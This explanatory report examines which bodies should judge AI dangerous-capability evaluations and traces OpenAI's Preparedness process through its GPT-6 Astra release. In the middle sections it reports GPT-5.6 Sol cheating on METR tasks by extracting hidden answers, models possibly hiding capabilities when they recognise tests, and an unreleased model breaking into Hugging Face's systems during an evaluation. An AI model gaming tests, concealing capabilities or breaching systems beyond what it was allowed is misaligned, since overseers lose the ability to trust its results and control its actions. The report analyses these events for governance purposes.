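# Who should judge the results of dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models: elected, executive or technical bodies

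## What is being judged, and which bodies could judge it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models ("frontier" models) run these tests, as do some government institutes and private testing organisations. METR, a research group that also tests models, compared company rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that three dangers come up most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. A test can be as simple as a set of exam questions on virology, or it can be a trial in which people with little training attempt a difficult task with the model's help.

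A test result is a score or a description. Someone still has to rule formally on whether it means the model has crossed a threshold, and that ruling is called the determination.

### If-then rules and the thresholds in them

Evaluation results are usually judged against a capability threshold, a stated level of capability at which stronger safeguards or restrictions are required. Companies publish their thresholds in frontier safety policies, which are built on conditional promises. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the form of these promises in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

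In his worked example, the trigger is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it. Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on what should happen if it arrives.

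By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns different uses to these and two alternatives, compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act. It is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so it works best as a first filter. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. US aviation rules, for instance, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. This is the most principled type, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to rely on it. As a compromise, the paper recommends that companies use risk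 thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, also favours capability thresholds as a compromise. One of the open questions it lists is how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

Governments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul wanted to identify common thresholds for severe risk, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that no single authoritative set exists. The company thresholds that METR collected also differ. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "high" level covers a meaningful boost to someone with a science or engineering education,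 while some help to a PhD-level expert with a known threat rates only "medium". Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale". Each company has had to choose an attacker, an amount of help and a point of comparison, and a model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### The five jobs

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it would help a beginner to make a biological weapon. Between the question and a settled answer lie five jobs. (The figures are invented.)

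1. Setting the threshold. Someone writes down, before the test, that stronger safeguards are due if the model gives a person with basic biology training "meaningful help" towards a known pathogen, compared with an internet search.
2. Testing the model. Testers recruit a hundred such people and give them harmless stand-in tasks. Fifty have the model and fifty have only the internet. In the first group 24 succeed, in the second 10.
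3. Making the determination. Someone rules that a rise in the success rate from 20 to 48 per cent is, or is not, meaningful help.
4. Deciding the consequence. The choices include filters on the model's answers, access for vetted laboratories only, a delay, or no release at all.
5. Reviewing the decision. Someone who took no part in it checks whether the ruling followed from the evidence, and ideally can reverse it.

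The second job is measurement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that a network of government institutes shares the view that evaluations are often used to gather evidence for assessing claims. Testers may pick tasks that are too easy or fail to draw out all that the model can do, but a second team can look for these errors by running the trial again.

Whether 28 percentage points is too much depends on how much weight to give a small chance of mass death against the good the model might do for medicine, and on how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. A second trial cannot answer those questions. Koessler and colleagues add the question of how to value a human life and future generations, and note that companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model. Regulators of older industries have not agreed on an answer either. The yearly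 probability they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. Some of this 100,000-fold spread may reflect real differences in what the activities are worth and what prevention costs, but better measurement of accidents would not remove it.

The determination requires judgement as well as measurement. If the threshold had specified "a rise of more than 20 points", the third job would be arithmetic. Because it used the word "meaningful" instead, whoever makes the determination must also decide what counts as meaningful. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". A precise number has a drawback, though, because a developer can aim to land just below it. If a test is inconclusive, whoever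 makes the determination must also choose which mistake to risk.

If one company does all five jobs, it checks its own work. The remedy is separation of functions, which means giving some of the jobs to different bodies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records one version of this principle, that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. But Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, warn that even the line between designing a test and running it can be unclear, and a body that interprets results may need to know much about how the designers built the test.

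A draft US bill that Anthropic has been promoting shows that the work could be split four ways. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which draws on reporting by Politico, Congress would set the threshold in law at a risk of $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or injured. A private evaluator on a government register would test the models and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The Commerce Department would then take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt the release. The developer could still pay the evaluator, on the important condition that the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence.

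### Three kinds of body

An elected body is one that the public votes for, such as a legislature or a city council. An executive body consists of the people who run an organisation. A technical body is a public or private organisation that has its role because of its expertise in testing.

The words "elected" and "executive" are both ambiguous. Voters elect some boards, such as many American school boards, but shareholders elect company boards. A company board answers to the company's owners, so it is not an elected body in the sense above. "Executive" can refer to a company's managers or to a government's executive branch, which includes the president or ministers and the agencies under them. A president is elected, but a president who blocks a model does so as head of the executive branch, without the debate and vote that a legislature would need. Technical bodies can also be part of the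 executive branch, as the British institute is.

The argument for elected bodies starts with consent. The people who would die in an engineered epidemic never agreed to the risk, and a legislature is the closest available substitute for asking them. Voters can also remove representatives whose judgement they reject. Koessler and colleagues appeal to this kind of legitimacy when they call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds, although regulators answer to voters only indirectly.

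However, a body also needs competence, meaning the knowledge, staff, access and time to do its job well. Few legislators could say whether the trial with a hundred beginners was a good one, and a legislature that takes months over a bill cannot easily rule on a model due out next week. This is a strong objection to giving elected bodies the second and third jobs, but a much weaker one to giving them the first, because a legislator can hold a sound view on how much help a stranger should get with a pathogen without knowing how to run the trial.

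Executive bodies can act quickly and offer a person to hold responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to own every consequential decision, so that others can question that person afterwards, because responsibility tends to become unclear in committees. A company's executives already have the model, the data and the staff, and can stop a release the same day. At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives judge the results, under different forms of oversight. A government's executive branch lacks that direct access, but it has intelligence that the companies lack about who is trying to build weapons and where society is vulnerable.

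Company executives have a conflict of interest because they gain from a release and would be ruling on whether to allow it. Koessler and colleagues note the strong incentive to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. Governments have a less obvious conflict of interest. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments rely on these companies for their own operations and in some cases for investment and taxes. An executive branch with wide discretion could also favour or punish a firm for reasons unrelated to the test.

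The case for technical bodies is their expertise, and the biology example shows how much of it the work can require. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, a serious test may call for skilled prompting, questions from specialists, classified data on pathogens and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. They say government institutes are independent and have access to secrets, but cost the public a lot of money. Private groups are more flexible and can repeat one another's work, but they are less accountable to the public, and a group that depends on developers for its income has a reason to please them.

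Technical bodies lack authority. Knowing how much a model helps a beginner does not give anyone the right to decide how much help society should tolerate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes this criticism of the British institute, which was created by a ministerial decision rather than a law and cannot block a release. More power would not be enough by itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

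The expertise is also in dispute. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of outside evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Such attacks damage a body whose whole claim to the job is that people can trust its results, even though they don't show that any result is wrong.

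### What the Oxford survey found

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence on what specialists think. In autumn 2024, researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD's AI policy unit invited 379 people to take part, 268 from the OECD's expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 did. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). All questions were optional, and roughly 115 to 130 people answered each question discussed below.

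| Who should do it | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Set thresholds: AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Set thresholds: companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Set thresholds: governments alone | −0.42 |
| Set thresholds: governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Set thresholds: panels of stakeholders | +1.08 |
| Verify whether a model exceeds them: accredited third parties | +1.28 |
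| Verify: state actors | +0.89 |
| Verify: AI companies, by self-assessment | +0.79 |

Of all the statements in the survey, participants disagreed most strongly with the two that left thresholds "solely" to companies. Conflicts of interest explain a good part of this, judging by the +1.54 rating for the statement that they can influence the setting of thresholds. None of the statements about verification contained the word "solely", so a participant could endorse all three verifiers at once. The table therefore does not show that experts distrust companies with thresholds but trust them with verification.

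The most favoured option, the stakeholder panel, doesn't fit any of the three kinds of body. The questionnaire's example includes governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, but doesn't specify who decides when they disagree. "Governments" could also mean a parliament, a minister or an agency. The survey therefore doesn't show whether experts want elected bodies to set thresholds. As might be expected of a sample of experts, respondents rated input from academic and research institutions (+1.43) well above input from the public (+0.66), and some doubted that the public knows enough to contribute much.

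Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive rather than authoritative. The sample was skewed, with only about a fifth of participants from the private sector. Those participants were less supportive of outside scrutiny, averaging +0.5, against +1.33 for everyone else, on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold.

Participants wanted government authorities to be able to enforce what companies must do after a model exceeds a threshold (+1.46), but were lukewarm about leaving the choice of safeguards mainly to the companies (+0.48). None of the statements covered who should have the power to overturn a determination.

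## Test results that leave the answer open

It matters who judges test results because the same results can allow opposite rulings. This was true of two of the most careful measurements published in 2026, one of an AI model's ability to do software work and the other of how much models help beginners in a biology laboratory.

### One model with three scores

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can handle. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the difficulty of most tasks is measured by how long skilled people typically take to do them. The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model has about an even chance on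 a task that would take a skilled newcomer two hours, not that the model works for two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measure matters for judging whether a model is dangerous because a model that could finish long research projects alone might automate AI research, one of the three dangers that company policies most often cover.

In June METR (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to choose how to score the cheating, and the choice changed the result more than twentyfold.

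| How METR scores the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

Counting cheating attempts as failures suits a threshold about AI research, since a real research problem has no hidden answer to copy. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. The case for counting the attempts as successes is stronger for a threshold about cyberattacks, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a computer system is close to the ability in question. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

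The 95% intervals give the range of horizons that fit the data reasonably well. The widest extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so it hardly sets an upper limit. The upper limit is uncertain partly because the suite has few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, which METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 take a person eight hours or more. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR called none of the three figures robust. It regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, and two of the figures are above that threshold. The third, 11.3 hours, depends on METR having caught the cheating, and its interval extends well past 16 hours.

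Even a clean score would need interpretation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

METR still reached a conclusion, using other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond its rivals, so METR did not believe that it would enable fully automated AI research or that it had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement. This is reasonable, but the trend is least reliable as evidence when a model makes a sudden jump, which is what a threshold should catch. In July, OpenAI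 ruled in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the model had not reached even the lower threshold, "High". Nobody could have derived either judgement from the time horizons alone.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a real trial similar to the invented one with a hundred beginners. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the five tasks, which together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who graded the samples did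 not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models helped and little evidence that they didn't. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet but no AI, and 40 per cent with AI. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

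Other parts of the data suggest that AI helped somewhat. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. After seeing the low success rates, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The bottom of that interval would mean that AI made beginners less likely to succeed, and a value near the top would mean that it helped about as much as in the invented trial, where success rose 2.4-fold. The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves some caution because the team had not planned it in advance.

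A very large benefit to beginners therefore looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The trial does not show the same for 2026 models, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Researchers from RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, later read the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports that the 2025 models often gave wrong advice, even on a step that needed no manual skill, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes. A new trial could therefore find that models help beginners more, though better advice does not guarantee success in the lab. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a participant who passed every task had not shown that they could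 do the whole job.

An earlier test of a different kind had given a different answer about Claude Opus 4, one of the models the beginners in the laboratory could use. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer important errors than those with only the internet, and Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards. Planning on paper and working in a laboratory are different skills, so both results may be right, and someone has to decide which skill the threshold is about. Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, so they would not find the laboratory result very reassuring.

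### How far results hold outside the test

Evaluators make only limited claims about what their results show outside the test setting. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told Huo that it is "very difficult" to make sure the results show much beyond the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that the score gains more sources of variation each time a test expands, from a model to a system to several systems working together. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, another research nonprofit, still ranks evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

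Test scores can be checked against performance on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents succeeded at 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours should complete more than half of METR's tasks of that length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that the time-horizon charts badly overstate what AI can do. The comparison is loose because the agents and the tasks both differ, but METR says its tasks are tidier than most real work and have answers that a computer can check, which is a reason to expect a gap. Even if Naam is right, a ruling that relied on real-world performance could have gone out of date within months, since OpenAI's estimate for these tasks was only 13 per cent in March.

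METR has tried to narrow the gap with its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

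A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to observe models that believe nobody is watching. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the worry is that a model will hide what it can do. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of any long-term goal. That makes deliberate concealment less of a worry, but it doesn't make a score like GPT-5.6 Sol's more reliable.

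Evaluators are also short of time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. Huo reports that SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, one fewer than agreed. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment.

More access would help, but it would not remove all the doubt. METR saw internal evidence on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the headline estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as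 before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read the findings as meaning that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### A rule for deciding under doubt

Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a model has crossed a threshold. Whoever makes the ruling risks one of two mistakes. Restricting a model that has not crossed the threshold causes a loss *F* (for false alarm), which includes the medical and commercial uses that people give up. Leaving a model unrestricted when it has crossed causes a loss *M* (for missed danger), which is the harm a restriction would have prevented minus the losses it would have caused. This simple version counts a correct ruling as zero loss.

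Restricting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Not restricting is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. It is better to restrict when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The fraction on the right is the cut-off. The table applies it to a model with a one-in-five chance of having crossed the threshold (*p* = 0.2), with costs measured in units of *F*.

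| *F* : *M* | Cut-off | Expected cost of restricting | Expected cost of not restricting | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Do not restrict |
| 1 : 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | Restrict |

Two bodies can therefore read the same test report, agree on the probability and rule differently, without either misreading the evidence. More testing might not resolve their disagreement. New evidence that raised *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 would change neither ruling.

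How a decision-maker weighs *M* against *F* also depends on how much of each it bears. Imagine that for society as a whole *M* is nine times *F*, but that a developer bears all of *F*, in lost sales, and only a ninth of *M*, because most of the victims would be strangers. The two are then equal for the developer, and it will release a model that society would want it to restrict. Company executives therefore have a conflict of interest even if they are honest about the evidence. A government agency may lean the other way if people blame it for disasters but seldom for useful products that never appear.

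Under the rule, a technical body could estimate *p* and a body with more democratic authority could set the cut-off. But evaluators don't usually publish a *p*. METR instead stated what it believed about GPT-5.6 Sol, which already involves a judgement about how much doubt is acceptable.

Bodies can also disagree about the evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR read the argument and some non-public material, and said in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a weaker claim than saying the risk was high, but it would be enough to change a ruling if the developer had to prove that the risk was very low.

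### Who has to prove what

People who want a restriction often have to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The burden of proof shifts to those who want fewer safeguards if the standard requires stronger ones whenever the developer "cannot rule out" a crossing. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

In the laboratory trial, the outcome depends on which standard applies. Suppose the threshold is a doubling of a beginner's success rate on a typical task. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which means no effect, so the trial hasn't shown a doubling, and the models stay below the threshold if a doubling must be shown. But the interval also includes 2, so the trial hasn't ruled out a doubling, and the same models need stronger safeguards if it must be ruled out. If the threshold were a tripling, the models would fall below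 it under either standard, because the whole interval is below 3.

The standard also changes what a developer gains from a poor test. A small or hurried trial will probably find nothing, which helps the developer if others must prove the danger. If the developer must rule the danger out, the wide uncertainty interval from such a trial counts against the developer, who then has a reason to pay for a larger one. This second standard will restrict some harmless models, and more of them if models improve faster than the tests do. On the time-horizon data alone, METR could have ruled out very little about GPT-5.6 Sol.

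If the standard is taken literally, no developer could meet it, because no finite test brings *p* down to zero. "Cannot rule out" has to mean that *p* is above some small number, and choosing that number is again a choice about *F* and *M*. If the ratio of *F* to *M* is 1:9, the number is 10 per cent, and if the ratio is 1:99, it is 1 per cent. If nobody writes the number down before the test, whoever makes the determination can choose it after seeing the result.

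## OpenAI: executives decide on staff advice, under a board committee

At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides how much doubt to accept. The rules are in the second version of OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). It covers three dangers (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself) and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. OpenAI aims these thresholds at harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

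### From a test score to a decision

The process starts with automated tests. For each one, OpenAI's staff choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could make it do. They still treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. The scores go into a Capabilities Report.

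The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the report. It can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The group makes a "holistic judgment" that considers both the scores and how sound the tests were, so a high score alone doesn't decide the outcome. This gives the group about as much discretion as the word "meaningful" allowed in the invented biology trial.

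If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. A model at High needs such safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must announce the change, stay stricter than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

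The group only advises. "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or the designated person, makes every final decision, including how much remaining risk to accept. It can reject the group's recommendation or decide without one, since the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, so it could decline to reappoint a member whose advice it disliked. The one internal check is that any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material, which would make it hard for leadership to overrule the group in secret.

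Leadership also controls the thresholds, because changes to the framework go through the same process. The first version, published in December 2023, also covered persuasion, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI dropped that category in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and needed remedies across society. That may be right, but the process did not require anyone outside the company to agree.

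| Job | Who does it at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Testing the model | OpenAI's staff, with outsiders when OpenAI thinks the case warrants it |
| Making the determination | The Safety Advisory Group makes a finding, and leadership has the final say |
| Deciding the consequence | Leadership, on the group's recommendation |
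| Reviewing the decision | The board's Safety and Security Committee, and the full board |

### The committee above the executives

Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. They can use these powers after leadership has decided, and OpenAI itself wrote the framework that grants them.

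The attorneys general of Delaware and California strengthened the committee's position in October 2025. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the two attorneys general set conditions for not objecting. Delaware News (2025) reported that, under Delaware's conditions, the nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not to the company, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* adds that the committee can require safeguards up to and including a halt to a release. On safety matters, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's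 mission, not the financial interests of its shareholders.

A right of approval is stronger than a right to reverse, because the company needs the committee's consent before it acts. The difference may be small in practice, since the California agreement describes the right as "consistent with current practice". Its effect also depends largely on which decisions the company has to bring to the committee.

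The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had been general counsel of Sony. The four had expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, but none was a biologist. They had to rely on the company for test results, as any outside directors would.

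Kolter cannot sit on the company's board. Other committee members can, and any who do would review the decisions of a company they also help govern. Delaware required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Kolter counts as one of the two.

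Voters elect both attorneys general, although both are state executive officials. The conditions they set determine who reviews OpenAI's safety decisions, but the company and its nonprofit still judge the test results.

### What happened when the board dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost the entire staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the episode set off the restructuring that led to the 2025 agreements.

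The dispute showed that a board's decision holds only if the people who run the company will carry it out. It does not show how well a board would interpret a test result, because it was not about one. Staff would have less reason to revolt over a halt to one model than over the loss of their chief executive, especially if the Safety Advisory Group had recommended the halt. But directors who remember 2023 may hesitate to overrule a chief executive on a major release. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an advocacy group, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal was arguably a failed attempt to do so.

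### Astra goes through the process

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI thought might reach Critical, the top level of its scale. In July 2026, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, the night before, it had concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

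On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first Critical model and set out some of the evidence. A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

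Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. It might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of the protected area of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

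This is strong evidence about a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that counted as "many" critical systems, and it chose the answer that was more burdensome for the company.

In the same post, OpenAI also ruled that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and this second ruling mattered more for the release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. About one request in twelve therefore got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other filters to catch it. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Staff are supposed to set a required level of performance for each safeguard, but OpenAI did not publish those levels in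 the post, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra's 91.5 per cent passed comfortably or narrowly.

On 3 September OpenAI began a limited rollout. It reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers at first.

### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had described the missing response to Critical capabilities as a gap, and the gap remained when Astra arrived. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

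After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused only some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal obligations, says that OpenAI had in the past treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. This weakens the defence that "cannot rule out" is not yet a determination, and that the duty to halt had therefore not begun on 7 August. A better defence is that the stricter controls of August were the missing standard, and that work continued only where it met them. But in that case OpenAI's own staff wrote the standard when the model was already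 finished or nearly finished and the company wanted to release it. The safeguards may have been good, but OpenAI had not fixed its response to a Critical model in advance, which is the purpose of an if-then rule.

### Who is on record

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who spoke for it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical, and pauses some work on Astra | An unsigned company post |
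| 18 August | OpenAI announces changes to its safety rules and discloses the two-week training pause | An unsigned post, and chief scientist Jakob Pachocki at a press briefing |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient | An unsigned post, and research vice-president Amelia Glaese at a press briefing |
| 3 September | Limited rollout begins | The company |

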